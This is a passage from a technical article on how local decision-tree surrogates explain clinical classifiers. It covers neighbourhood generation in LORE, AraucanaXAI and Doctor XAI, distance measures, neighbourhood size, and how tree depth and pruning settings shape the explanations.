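In the paper's example of a swap, a 25-year-old clerk who wants to borrow 10,000 exchanges job and loan amount with a 30-year-old in another job who wants 5,000. The result is a 25-year-old in the other job who wants 5,000 and a 30-year-old clerk who wants 10,000. All copies are identical at the start, so swapping changes nothing and only the random replacements create variety.

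The score that steers the search is

score(z) = [f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

Here x is the patient, z is a copy, f gives the classifier's decision, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A copy at distance 0.1 scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if it also triggers the alarm and 0.9 if it doesn't. The last term subtracts 1 for exact copies of the patient, so the search can't return its starting population.

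LORE then repeats the search with the first bracket changed to f(z) ≠ f(x), which rewards copies that don't trigger the alarm. In either search, a copy with the wanted decision scores at least 1, however distant it is, and a copy with the other decision scores less than 1, so closeness only affects the ranking of copies with the same decision. LORE fits its tree to the copies from both searches, which together form the neighbourhood.

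The distance has to cope with numbers and categories together. If h of the m features are categories, LORE uses

d(x, z) = (h / m) · (mismatch on the categories) + ((m − h) / m) · (normalised distance on the numbers)

The mismatch distance records only whether two categories are the same, so a patient with pneumonia is as far from one with bronchitis as from one with a broken wrist. *Interpreting Categorical Data Classifiers using Explanation based Locality* points out that this distance ignores how similar two categories are, and that neighbourhoods built on it are less likely to represent the classifier's behaviour near the case. Turning the categories into numbers isn't a safe alternative, because most have no order.

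In a two-feature illustration with a random forest as the classifier, LORE's neighbours lay more densely around the decision boundary than uniformly random ones, but the scoring doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the classifier raises the alarm when lactate is above 2, and the patient's lactate is 3.5. The search for alarm cases favours values close to 3.5, and the search for non-alarm cases favours values just below 2. If no alarm case has a lactate between 2 and 3, the tree puts its cut-off at about 2.5. A doctor would then read that lowering lactate to 2.5 would stop the alarm, but it would actually have to fall to 2. This may be one reason why so many of LORE's counterfactuals failed when Guidotti and colleagues checked them against the classifier.

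LORE needs no training data, only the ranges of the features and, if possible, their distributions, so it can be used on a commercial classifier whose training records are secret. But the score it uses to select altered copies of the patient does not measure whether such a patient could exist. Naretto, in a doctoral thesis from the academic year 2022–2023, designed a variant of a local rule-based method that aims to give stable explanations and counterfactuals that people can act on. Guidotti and colleagues had already noted the need for such counterfactuals, since a loan applicant, for example, cannot lower their age.

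### Real neighbours with interpolated ones between them

AraucanaXAI comes from the University of Pavia, where researchers developed it with medicine in mind. They introduced it in the workshop paper *Tree-based local explanations of machine learning model predictions* (2021). Parimbelli, Buonocore and colleagues (2023), in *Why did AI get this one wrong?*, then tested it in situations common in medicine, such as a physician who disagrees with the prediction or a prediction that is unreliable because data are scarce. Unlike LORE, the method starts from real patients:

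1. Find the training patients nearest to the one in question.
2. Add synthetic patients to them, normally by interpolation.
3. Label all of them with the classifier's answers.
4. Fit a decision tree and follow the patient's path through it.

The example in the package's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *araucana-xai* page, fits a tree at most three questions deep to the 150 nearest patients and 100 synthetic ones. The example's classifier returns yes/no labels instead of scores, so the tree has the weaknesses of label trees described above.

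The package relies on a library for the Gower distance, which handles mixed data. Each numerical feature contributes the difference between two patients divided by the feature's range in the data. Each categorical feature contributes 0 if the patients match and 1 if they don't. The distance is the average of these contributions. Suppose the patient is 70, has a lactate of 3.0 and is not diabetic, and the data cover a range of 80 years in age and 10 mmol/L in lactate. A 60-year-old diabetic with a lactate of 2.0 is at distance (0.125 + 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.41. A 30-year-old without diabetes and with a lactate of 6.0 is at (0.5 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.27 and so counts as nearer, though most doctors would disagree. Yes/no features weigh heavily because any difference in them contributes 1, the maximum.

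The usual interpolation is SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique. Researchers developed it for training classifiers on data in which one outcome is rare, and *Using machine learning to predict health-related quality of life outcomes*, a study of patients with brain tumours, uses it that way. SMOTE takes a patient from the rarer class and finds that patient's nearest neighbours within the same class, five of them in the brain tumour study. It then places a new patient at a random point on the line between the patient and one of those neighbours:

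new = a + λ · (b − a), with λ between 0 and 1

If patient a has a creatinine of 100 µmol/L and a urea of 6 mmol/L, patient b has 180 and 12, and λ is 0.25, the new patient has a creatinine of 120 and a urea of 7.5. Both values rise together, so the new patient looks like a plausible case of mild kidney trouble. LIME could easily have combined one patient's creatinine with the other's urea.

Categorical values cannot be interpolated, so the oversampling library that AraucanaXAI uses includes a version of SMOTE that gives the new patient the most common category among the neighbours.

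When SMOTE prepares training data, it gives the new patient the same class as the two real ones. This label can be badly wrong. For example, one septic patient may have a temperature of 39.5 °C and another 34.9 °C, and halfway between them is a healthy 37.2 °C. A wrong label does no harm in a surrogate, because the classifier relabels the new patient.

Two limits of SMOTE matter more here. First, it needs some patients of the rarer class to start from, so if the classifier gives all 150 neighbours the same label, it has nothing to interpolate between. The package also offers methods that draw new patients uniformly at random or according to the statistics of the sample. Second, SMOTE interpolates only between patients of the same class, so the new patients make the rarer class denser but don't necessarily fill the gap between the classes, where the tree has to place its cut-off.

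AraucanaXAI's trees agree with the classifier on most of the patients they explain. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), for example, they agreed on 48 of 50 COVID-19 patients. Related methods also rely on real data. DLIME, a variant of LIME, avoids random sampling by choosing its neighbourhood from clusters of real patients. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) selects and refines a representative set of data before growing its tree.

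### Patients with a history of visits

All these methods need one row of values per patient, but a hospital record is often a series of visits, each with a list of diagnosis codes. Panigutti and colleagues built Doctor XAI for such records and used it to explain Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from the past ones. They trained Doctor AI on 7,499 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital who had at least two visits. The records contained 4,880 different codes, with about 13 per visit.

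The codes come from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which arranges diagnoses in a hierarchy. The part before the dot gives the general condition and the part after it gives the details. Code 276, for example, covers disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance, and 276.4 is one specific disorder among them. Doctor XAI uses this hierarchy to judge how similar two diagnoses are, with the Wu-Palmer formula:

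similarity(c₁, c₂) = 2 · steps(L, R) / (steps(c₁, L) + steps(c₂, L) + 2 · steps(L, R))

R is the top of the hierarchy, L is the lowest category that contains both codes, and "steps" counts the links between two points. For codes 276.1 and 276.2, L is 276. If 276 is three steps below the top, their similarity is 6 / (1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Code 250.0, for diabetes, is in the same chapter as 276.1 but in a different block. For these two codes, L is the chapter, which is one step below the top and three steps above each code, so their similarity is 2 / (3 + 3 + 2) = 0.25. For codes from different chapters, L is the top itself, and their similarity is 0.

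Doctor XAI defines the distance between two visits as the smallest total of edits that turns one list of codes into the other. Adding or deleting a code counts as 1, and replacing one code with another counts as 1 minus their similarity. Turning a visit with 276.1 and 530.1 into a visit with only 276.2 takes a replacement (0.25) and a deletion (1), so the distance is 1.25. Unless the program sorts the codes first, two visits that list 276.1 and 530.1 in opposite orders have a distance of 2, although their diagnoses are identical.

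The method compares two patients by aligning their visits with dynamic time warping, which finds the alignment with the smallest total distance and can match one visit in a series to several in the other. Two patients whose illness took the same course at different speeds can therefore be close.

Doctor XAI then selects the k nearest real patients and alters them instead of the patient whose prediction is being explained. Panigutti and colleagues did this so that the classifier's predictions would vary. Altered copies of a single patient might all get the same prediction, which would leave the tree with nothing to split.

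The alteration removes diagnoses. The program picks a code at random from the history and masks every code with the same prefix. In the paper's example, a patient has four visits:

- 276.1, 276.2
- 276.4, 530.1
- 507, 530
- 276.2, 530.19

If the program picks 276.4, it removes all the 276 codes. The synthetic patient then has an empty first visit, 530.1 in the second, 507 and 530 in the third, and 530.19 in the fourth. The history contains seven different codes, so masking each one separately would allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, most of them uninformative. Removing 276.1 but keeping 276.2 and 276.4, for instance, still leaves a patient with a disturbed fluid balance. The codes fall into only three groups, 276, 507 and 530, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to mask whole groups, each isolating a distinct set of conditions.

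Panigutti and colleagues preferred masking to replacing codes because it puts less noise into the data. But masking never adds a diagnosis, so every synthetic patient has fewer recorded diagnoses than the real patient it came from. Only differences between the real neighbours show how the classifier would respond if someone developed a new condition.

A tree can't take a series of visits as input, so the program turns the series into a single row. It gives each code a number by adding 1/2 if the code occurs in the last visit, 1/4 if it occurs in the one before, 1/8 for the visit before that, and so on. In the unmasked example, 276.2 occurs in the first and fourth visits and gets 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625. Code 530.1 occurs only in the second visit and gets 0.125. Each pattern of visits gives a different number, so the conversion loses no information about when a code occurred.

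With this encoding, a reader can work out from the tree's cut-offs when a diagnosis occurred. For example, one rule that Panigutti and colleagues show requires a value above 0.12 for diagnosis code 584.5, a kind of acute kidney failure. The patient in this example had four visits, so the rule means that the diagnosis occurred at least once in the last three.

But the halving code works less well for classifiers that respond mainly to how often a diagnosis recurs. A diagnosis made only at the last visit gets 0.5, while one made at all three earlier visits gets 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. No single cut-off on this number can rank the recurring diagnosis higher, so the tree needs several questions to express recurrence, and the explanation becomes long and hard to read.

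Doctor XAI also has a version for data without a hierarchy. It turns the neighbours into rows and draws each synthetic value from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of that column among the neighbours. It then converts the synthetic rows back into visits so that the classifier can score them. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes every feature is independent of the others. LIME makes the same assumption, but over a larger group of patients. On average, the trees from this version matched the classifier less closely than those from the version with masking.

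### Impossible patients and stand-in variables

Drawing each variable independently can produce a patient who weighs 60 kg, is 1.70 m tall and has a body mass index of 35, although that height and weight give an index of 21. It can also produce a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one. The hospital never trained its classifier on such patients, so its predictions for them may not be sensible, and a tree fitted to those predictions may describe behaviour that never occurs on a ward. Using realistic patients avoids this problem but makes it harder to separate the effects of related variables.

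Take the earlier classifier that uses creatinine and ignores urea. Here are two possible neighbourhoods of 100 patients:

| Patient | Classifier | Realistic neighbourhood | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| High creatinine, high urea | Alarm | 50 | 25 |
| High creatinine, normal urea | Alarm | 0 | 25 |
| Normal creatinine, high urea | No alarm | 0 | 25 |
| Normal creatinine, normal urea | No alarm | 50 | 25 |

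With alarms coded as 1 and the rest as 0, the squared error before any split is 25 in both neighbourhoods. In the realistic neighbourhood, splitting on either creatinine or urea reduces it to 0, so the tree may again split on urea instead of creatinine. With independent draws, splitting on creatinine still reduces the error to 0 but splitting on urea leaves it at 25, so the tree can only choose creatinine, which is correct.

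So the unrealistic patients are the informative ones, and a few are enough. If the realistic neighbourhood contained 45, 5, 5 and 45 patients instead, a split on urea would leave an error of 9, and the tree would still split on creatinine. LORE tends to generate such patients by itself because its score favours copies with normal creatinine and high urea. Lowering creatinine is enough to stop the alarm, and lowering urea as well would move the copy further from the patient.

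Real classifiers are rarely as simple as this one. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, often splits on creatinine in some trees and on urea in others, because either works in the training data. A patient with high creatinine and normal urea might then get a risk of about 0.5. If the neighbourhood has many such patients, the surrogate tree needs extra leaves for them. It describes the forest correctly, but it uses its few splits on patients that hospitals rarely see.

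The two test results rarely diverge, but they do in a stomach bleed. The body mass index of 35 at 60 kg, however, is an arithmetic mistake. A good sampler would exclude that mistake but keep the divergent results that a bleed produces.

The program can draw related values together. It first draws a creatinine, then draws a urea from real patients with a similar creatinine. Most synthetic patients then get a matching pair, and the mismatch seen in patients with a bleed appears about as often as it does in the hospital. For values calculated from others, such as the body mass index or a questionnaire total, the program should alter the components and recalculate the result. It can then discard any synthetic patient with medically impossible values, such as a diastolic pressure above the systolic. Researchers who argued for such domain constraints in 2025 wanted to use experts' knowledge even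 earlier, before the classifier is trained. For example, heart rate measurements could be grouped into episodes that a cardiologist would recognise, so that the program could alter a whole episode instead of single points.

Doctor XAI's masking is an early form of such a constraint, since it removes related diagnoses together, but it covers only relations within the ICD-9 hierarchy. Acute kidney failure (584) often disturbs the fluid balance (276), but ICD-9 puts the two in different chapters, so the program can remove one and leave the other. If it rarely does so when making the neighbours, the tree can split on either code in place of the other.

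Medical constraints make the patients more believable, but they don't solve the stand-in problem. The more strictly the program makes creatinine and urea vary together, the harder it is to tell from the classifier's answers which one it uses. Removing duplicated variables before training the classifier does solve the problem. Buonocore, Nicora and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation of XAI on ALS 6-months mortality prediction*, using data on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. They kept the individual answers from a questionnaire on patients' abilities and dropped the section and total scores. A hospital that buys a classifier can't do this, because the inputs are already fixed.

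The same study shows that a tree can be useful even when it doesn't settle which variable the classifier uses. In AraucanaXAI's explanations, the first question was consistently whether a variable called "alive" was 0 or 1, and that variable disagreed with the outcome, death within six months, in only 2% of cases. This led the researchers to realise that they should have left "alive" out, and they removed it. The split alone couldn't prove that the classifier relied on "alive", because a variable so close to the outcome would probably match the classifier's predictions either way.

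For a classifier already in use, a sensible compromise is to fit the tree to realistic patients and then test the variables on the patient's path with a few extra queries. If urea is on that path, the program can query the classifier twice, once with urea set to normal and once with creatinine set to normal. If only the change in creatinine lowers the risk, the explanation should name creatinine. These queries also involve unusual patients, but there are only two and they don't affect the rest of the tree.

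### How near is near

A local explanation holds for the neighbourhood, so its size determines what "local" means. The eight patients from the earlier example show how much this can change. Our patient has a lactate of 3.0 and a pressure of 95. The table lists the eight by their Gower distance from this patient, calculated from the ranges of the two features in the example.

| Patient | Lactate | Pressure | Classifier's risk | Distance |
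|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3.0 | 95 | 0.8 | 0 |
| H | 3.5 | 90 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| D | 2.0 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| F | 3.0 | 115 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| B | 1.5 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| E | 2.5 | 120 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| C | 1.5 | 125 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| A | 1.0 | 120 | 0.1 | 0.76 |

With the two nearest patients, G and H, the risk is 0.8 for both. The tree makes no split and explains nothing.

With the four nearest patients, the best first split is on pressure at 97.5, which leaves an error of 0.045, compared with 0.06 for the best split on lactate. G and H end up together in a leaf with a risk of 0.8, so the whole explanation is "pressure 97.5 or lower", without lactate.

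The fifth nearest patient, B, has a low pressure and a low risk, so once B is added, low pressure alone no longer predicts a high risk. The tree now splits first on lactate at 2.5 and then on pressure at 105, and the explanation again needs both features. Each tree is right about the patients used to fit it, but a doctor who read the explanation from four patients would conclude that lactate did not affect the prediction.

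AraucanaXAI uses a fixed number of neighbouring patients, so how local the neighbourhood is depends on the size of the dataset. The 150 patients in the package's example would be 8.5% of the 1,756 training patients in the study of lateral sclerosis, but less than 0.4% of a database with 40,000 records. The default neighbourhood in the LUX software documentation is a share of the data, 0.1, which would be about 176 patients in the study and 4,000 in the database. As the dataset grows, the 150 nearest neighbours get closer to the patient being explained, while the nearest tenth of the data stays spread over much the same range of patients.

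Panigutti and colleagues tried 10, 30 and 50 real neighbours in Doctor XAI. The rules grew longer as the number rose, because the tree had to imitate a larger part of the boundary between the classifier's decisions. With the masking method, the tree also matched the classifier less closely. But a neighbourhood can be so small that it contains no boundary at all, as in the example with G and H. Too few patients also make the tree unstable from one run to the next.

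LORE requires half of the neighbours to have the opposite decision from the patient's, so the neighbourhood has no fixed radius and must reach at least as far as the nearest such cases that the search can find. That distance is short for a patient close to the alarm threshold, but for a patient far above it, the neighbourhood may include people who have little in common with the patient. The tree will then explain what separates the very ill from the moderately ill, which may still be useful but is not what readers would expect from a "local" explanation.

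Doctors can't tell from the tree alone how many patients were used to fit it, how many of them were real, or what ranges of age, lactate and other important values they covered. A program could easily print this information under the explanation.

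## How tree depth and minimum split size are chosen

Without a limit on depth or split size, the program keeps splitting until every leaf contains only patients with the same classifier score. A real classifier rarely gives two patients exactly the same score, so a tree fitted to LIME's default of 5,000 synthetic patients could have nearly 5,000 leaves. Twelve yes/no questions can separate at most 4,096 groups, so some patients would get a rule with 13 or more conditions. Such a tree matches the classifier on every synthetic patient, but few doctors would read a rule that long.

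The penalty Ω in LIME's formula is supposed to prevent this. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the tree's depth as Ω, but the formula adds Ω to a loss that grows with the number of neighbours. For the eight invented patients, the squared error is 0.60 at depth 0, 0.10 at depth 1 and 0 at depth 2. Adding the depth gives 0.60, 1.10 and 2.00, so the formula selects depth 0, a tree with no questions. With a thousand copies of each patient, the totals are 600, 101 and 2, so the formula selects depth 2, although the classifier hasn't changed.

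Programs either set a hard limit on the tree or penalize its complexity by an amount that someone has chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues set a hard limit of K features for a linear surrogate. They note that K could be as large as the user can handle or could differ from case to case, but they kept it constant and left other values to future work.

### Hard limits

The usual limits are the maximum depth, the minimum split size and the minimum leaf size. This is how they affect the tree for the eight patients and the explanation for our patient, whose risk according to the classifier is 0.80:

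| Setting | Leaves | R² | Patient's risk in the tree | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum split size 2, depth 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | Lactate above 2.25, pressure 105 or lower |
| Minimum split size 5 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.65 | Lactate above 2.25 |
| Maximum depth 1 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.65 | Lactate above 2.25 |
| Minimum leaf size 3 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.65 | Lactate above 2.25 |
| Minimum split size 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | None |

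With a minimum split size of 5, the program divides the eight patients by lactate and then stops, because each half has only four patients. The tree has a fairly high R² of 0.833, but it understates our patient's risk by 0.15, and the explanation no longer mentions blood pressure. If the hospital's alarm went off at 0.7, the classifier's estimate for our patient would trigger it, but the tree's would not.

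The three limits give the same result here, but they work differently. A depth limit stops every path after the same number of questions, however many patients are left. A minimum split size allows more questions where there are more patients. If the sampler puts most of the neighbours close to the patient whose prediction is being explained, a tree limited this way is most detailed there, as a local explanation should be.

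A minimum split size doesn't prevent tiny leaves. With a minimum of 20, a tree can still split a node of 20 records into 19 and 1. The predicted risk in the smaller leaf is then the classifier's output for a single record, possibly an artificial one. A minimum leaf size prevents this. It also implies a minimum split size, because a node must have at least twice as many records as the smallest allowed leaf to be split.

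A minimum leaf size can also prevent a split that matters. The tree for the five nearest patients (G, H, D, F and B) splits on lactate at 2.5 and then on pressure at 105, which leaves F alone in a leaf. A minimum leaf size of 2 prevents the second split, so F, G and H share a leaf with a risk of 0.70, and the explanation again uses only lactate.

A minimum split size of 20 is strict for a neighbourhood of 150 patients, where it is 13% of the total, but lenient for one of 5,000, where it is 0.4%. According to the *DecisionTreeRegressor* reference page, scikit-learn's regression tree also accepts the minimum split size and minimum leaf size as fractions. A value of 0.05 requires at least 250 patients in a neighbourhood of 5,000, or 8 in one of 150.

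When neighbours are weighted, a minimum leaf size based on their number can allow leaves that have little influence on the fit. With a kernel width of 1, a leaf with 100 copies at distance 2 from the patient passes a minimum leaf size of 20, but together the copies have only as much influence as 1.8 copies at distance zero. scikit-learn's minimum sizes count copies regardless of weight, but it offers a separate limit on a leaf's share of the total weight. The R package tree uses weighted counts, according to R Documentation's *Select Parameters for Tree*. A limit by weight is the better choice for a surrogate with a narrow kernel.

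### The defaults

A tree fitted without changing the settings uses the software's defaults, which vary widely between programs. R Documentation's *Control for Rpart Fits* lists the defaults for rpart, the R program that Therneau and Atkinson describe. PiML, a toolbox for interpretable models, uses scikit-learn's tree but changes some of the defaults.

| Software | Maximum depth | Minimum split size | Minimum leaf size | Other threshold |
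|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | None | 2 | 1 | None |
| rpart | 30 | 20 | 7 | A split must remove at least 1% of the initial error |
| tree | No setting | 10 | 5 | A node must have at least 1% of the initial error |
| PiML | 5 | 2 | 5 | None |

With default settings, scikit-learn grows the full four-leaf tree for the eight patients. The other three programs don't split the patients and predict 0.40 for everyone, because `rpart` needs at least 20 patients to make a split, `tree` needs at least 10, and PiML needs at least 5 on each side.

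scikit-learn's documentation warns that its defaults lead to fully grown trees, which can be very large. rpart's defaults suit data on real patients, whose outcomes are partly random, so that a split of a dozen patients may reflect nothing but chance. The program also adjusts one limit to the other. If the user sets only the minimum leaf size, RDocumentation explains, rpart makes the minimum split size three times as large, and if the user sets only the split size, it divides that by three. Two hospitals could therefore fit surrogates to the same classifier with the same neighbours and get different explanations because one uses Python and the other R. An explanation should come with its settings for this reason.

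### A price for each leaf

Cost-complexity pruning works by growing a large tree and then removing branches that don't improve the fit enough. It minimises

cost = error + α · (number of leaves)

Here α is the price of a leaf. For the eight patients, the costs at three prices are:

| Tree | Leaves | Error | α = 0.005 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then pressure in both halves | 4 | 0 | **0.020** | 0.20 | 0.80 |
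| Lactate, then pressure in the high half only | 3 | 0.01 | 0.025 | **0.16** | 0.61 |
| Lactate only | 2 | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.20 | **0.50** |
| No questions | 1 | 0.60 | 0.605 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

With a complexity penalty of 0.05, the best tree has three leaves. It drops the split on pressure for patients with low lactate, where the classifier's scores differ by only 0.1, but keeps the one for patients with high lactate. Our patient's explanation is unchanged. A depth limit cannot produce this tree, because a limit of 1 removes both pressure splits and a limit of 2 keeps both.

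The program doesn't need to try every possible tree. It finds the branch that is cheapest to remove, which scikit-learn calls the "weakest link". The price at which removing a branch pays off is

α = (error without the branch − error with it) / (number of leaves saved)

Pruning removes the split on pressure in the low-lactate half when the penalty per leaf reaches 0.01, and the one in the high-lactate half when it reaches 0.09. It removes the lactate split last, at 0.50. This gives four trees to choose from, each the best for a range of penalties.

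The complexity penalty has to suit the range of the classifier's scores. scikit-learn divides the error by the number of patients, so the thresholds in the example become 0.00125, 0.01125 and 0.0625. If a healthy patient's neighbours all have risks between 0.01 and 0.05, the average squared error before any split is at most 0.0004, so a penalty of 0.001 would remove the whole tree. rpart avoids this problem by expressing its threshold as a share of the initial error, so each split in a regression tree must raise R² by at least that share. In the example, the pressure split adds 0.017 to R² in the low-lactate half and 0.15 in the high-lactate half, so a threshold of 0.02 removes only the first.

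However, requiring each split to reduce the error by a minimum amount can stop the tree too early. In the earlier example of insulin and glucose, splitting on either feature alone does not reduce the error, so any positive minimum prevents the first split. scikit-learn's default minimum is zero, and it accepts a split that meets the minimum exactly. It would therefore split on one feature for no gain and then remove all the error by splitting on the other. Pruning afterwards keeps both splits at moderate complexity penalties, because it evaluates the branch as a whole.

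Pruning can also remove a split that matters for the patient and keep one that doesn't. Suppose a node of 100 synthetic patients includes 10 like our patient, with a risk of 0.9, and 90 with a risk of 0.5. Separating them reduces the total squared error by 1.44. Elsewhere in the tree, a split divides 1,000 patients into two equal groups whose average risks differ by only 0.1, but it reduces the error by 2.5. As the penalty for extra leaves rises, the split that separates the 10 patients is pruned first, although removing it changes our patient's score from 0.9 to 0.54. Giving nearby patients more weight makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

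### Choosing the depth by cross-validation

Instead of fixing the limits in advance, a program can try several and keep the one that works best on neighbours it didn't use for fitting. Li and colleagues do this in Tilia for depths from 2 to 10. They use 80% of the synthetic patients for fitting and 20% for testing, with K-fold cross-validation, which generally works as follows:

1. Divide the synthetic patients into K equal parts.
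2. For each depth, fit a tree to all the parts except one and measure how well it predicts the classifier's scores in the remaining part.
3. Repeat this until every part has served once as the test, and average the results.
4. Choose a depth and fit the final tree.

Testing nine depths with five-fold cross-validation takes 45 fits per explanation. On the largest dataset, with 168 features, Tilia took 5.40 seconds per explanation and LIME took 0.23. On the smallest, with four features, Tilia took 0.37 seconds and LIME took 0.06. A few seconds hardly matter to a doctor asking about one patient, but they could matter in a system that explains every score on a ward every few minutes.

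Cross-validation is unreliable with few neighbours. If the program leaves out each of the eight patients in turn and fits trees to the other seven, the trees with one question have a total squared error of 0.178 on the patients left out (R² = 0.70). The score of the trees with two levels depends on how ties are broken, because lactate and pressure tie for the second question in four of the eight fits. When G is left out, for example, a lactate cut-off of 3.25 and a pressure cut-off of 102.5 both separate H from E and F. The tree with the pressure question correctly predicts 0.8 for G, while the tree with the lactate question predicts 0.5.

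If every tie goes to blood pressure, the R² for two levels is 1, and if every tie goes to lactate, it is 0.67. A program that breaks ties at random would find one level better than two in a quarter of its runs, and blood pressure would then disappear from the explanation. scikit-learn breaks such ties at random unless the user fixes the random seed. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable, but the choice between the pressure and lactate questions is still arbitrary.

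With thousands of synthetic patients, the problem is instead that cross-validation tends to choose deep trees. A tree that predicts real patients' outcomes starts to fit chance events beyond a certain depth, and its error on new patients rises. But a typical classifier always gives the same score for the same record, so its scores contain no random noise to fit. Extra splits therefore keep reducing the surrogate's error as long as the leaves hold enough patients, and the program can always generate more.

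A tree needs more depth when the classifier uses more features. If a classifier adds up ten independent features with equal weights, each spread evenly over its range, then splitting one feature in the middle removes three quarters of the variance it contributes, or 7.5% of the total. A tree with three levels reaches an R² of 0.225, and one with ten levels reaches 0.75. Cross-validation would choose ten levels if there are enough patients to fill the leaves, though a linear surrogate with ten weights would match this classifier exactly.

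A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves. If Tilia fits it to 80% of 5,000 synthetic patients, a full tree has fewer than four patients per leaf on average. The reader sees only one path, with at most ten conditions. Some of these may concern the same feature and can be merged, so "lactate above 2" and "lactate above 3" become "lactate above 3". The number of leaves matters more for the counterfactuals, because Tilia has to search hundreds of leaves for the nearest one with a different prediction, and many of them contain only a few patients.

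Cross-validation measures only fidelity, so readability has to be accounted for separately. Li and colleagues write that they select the tree with the best trade-off between performance and interpretability, but they give no formula for the trade-off and don't report the depths they chose. This makes their trees hard to compare with others, since trees of depth 2 and depth 10 are very different explanations.

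### Fixed depths and what they cost

Many programs fix the depth in advance. The usage example for AraucanaXAI on Ecosyste.ms sets a maximum depth of 3 and a minimum leaf size of 1. Its 250 neighbours would average about 31 per leaf if the tree had all eight leaves, but the minimum allows a leaf with a single synthetic patient. A depth of 3 limits each explanation to three conditions, which a doctor can read quickly, but three may not be enough.

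In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a program that answers questions about a decision tree, such as what would have to change for a person to get a different decision. They trained a classifier on each of five public datasets, one on income and four on credit, and imitated it with trees of depth 3. For the local trees, they made 10,000 synthetic neighbours of each of 100 people. They measured fidelity as the share of held-out cases on which the tree and the classifier give the same label.

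| Dataset | Fidelity, global tree | Fidelity, local trees | Average conditions, global | Average conditions, local | People with a counterfactual from the local tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.921 | 0.946 | 2.98 | 1.27 | 100% |
| South German Credit | 0.767 | 0.952 | 2.93 | 2.03 | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.983 | 0.874 | 2.97 | 2.93 | 100% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 0.921 | 0.994 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 96% |
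| Australian Credit Approval | 0.905 | 0.991 | 2.28 | 1.64 | 80% |

The local trees did better on four of the five datasets and usually used fewer conditions than the limit allowed. They could stop splitting early because they imitated yes/no decisions, whereas a tree for risk scores would usually use all three levels.

The exception, Give Me Some Credit, is probably due in part to how the scores are calculated. About 93% of the people in that dataset belong to one class, so a global tree can agree with the classifier on most of them with few splits. Agreement is harder for the local trees if the neighbours lie close to the boundary between the two decisions.

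The high local scores are also partly due to the neighbourhoods. State and colleagues varied only the continuous features, by up to one standard deviation, and kept the others fixed. In South German Credit, 17 of the 20 features are ordered categories, so the local trees could split on only three features, and a fidelity of 0.952 does not measure how the classifier uses the other 17. REASONX found no counterfactual for 35% of the people in that dataset. State and colleagues attribute such failures to neighbourhoods too narrow to include both decisions.

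On the income data, a global tree of depth 3 agreed with the classifier on 92.1% of held-out people, one of depth 4 on 94.0% and one of depth 5 on 94.8%. The number of counterfactual rules per person rose much faster, from 4.3 to 7.4 and then 14.4. The number of leaves in the global trees grew exponentially with depth. The local trees stayed much smaller, and their fidelity was already high at shallow depths and soon stopped improving. Extra depth therefore stops being worthwhile sooner for a local tree than for a global one.

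A program could use figures like these to choose the shallowest tree whose fidelity is within a fixed margin of the best. For the global tree on the income data, it would choose depth 3 with a margin of 0.03 and depth 4 with a margin of 0.01. Statisticians often use one standard error as the margin, but with thousands of held-out cases the standard error is so small that it has little effect on the choice. Here the standard error is about 0.003, and the program would choose depth 5. A margin such as 0.01 or 0.03 has to come from someone who knows how much error the users can tolerate.

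Depth can also change what an auditor concludes about the classifier. State and colleagues measured how often changing only a person's sex reversed the surrogate's prediction. For the same classifier, this happened for 6.9% of 1,000 people at depth 3, 5.2% at depth 4 and 4.8% at depth 5. A hospital that wants to know whether its classifier treats men and women differently would do better to change the sex in the records and query the classifier directly.

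### Three questions for a model with dozens of variables

Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026) show in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* how much a shallow global tree can miss on clinical data. They analysed four drug trials in a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood. For each trial, they built a linear model of how much more a patient would benefit from the drug than from a placebo. Because the models combined dozens of coefficients, the team fitted a tree to each model's predictions, with a maximum depth of 3 and at least 5% of the patients in every leaf.

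| Drug | R² of the tree | Agreement on high or low benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone | 0.665 | 78.8% |
| Isosorbide mononitrate | 0.642 | 82.3% |
| Inorganic nitrite | 0.587 | 77.6% |
| Sildenafil | 0.540 | 80.6% |

These trees imitate a model of treatment benefit rather than a classifier, and they are global, so the figures don't show how well a local tree would do. Santana and colleagues describe no test of the trees on held-out patients, and the R² would probably be lower for new patients. The modest scores are to be expected, since three questions reached an R² of only 0.225 in the example with ten equal features. Here the features differ in importance, so a tree can do better by splitting on the most important ones.

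For about a fifth of the patients, the tree's and the model's predictions differ on whether the benefit is high or low, so a doctor who followed the tree would be departing from the model. The researchers present the trees as rules for use at the bedside, which seems premature at this level of fidelity.

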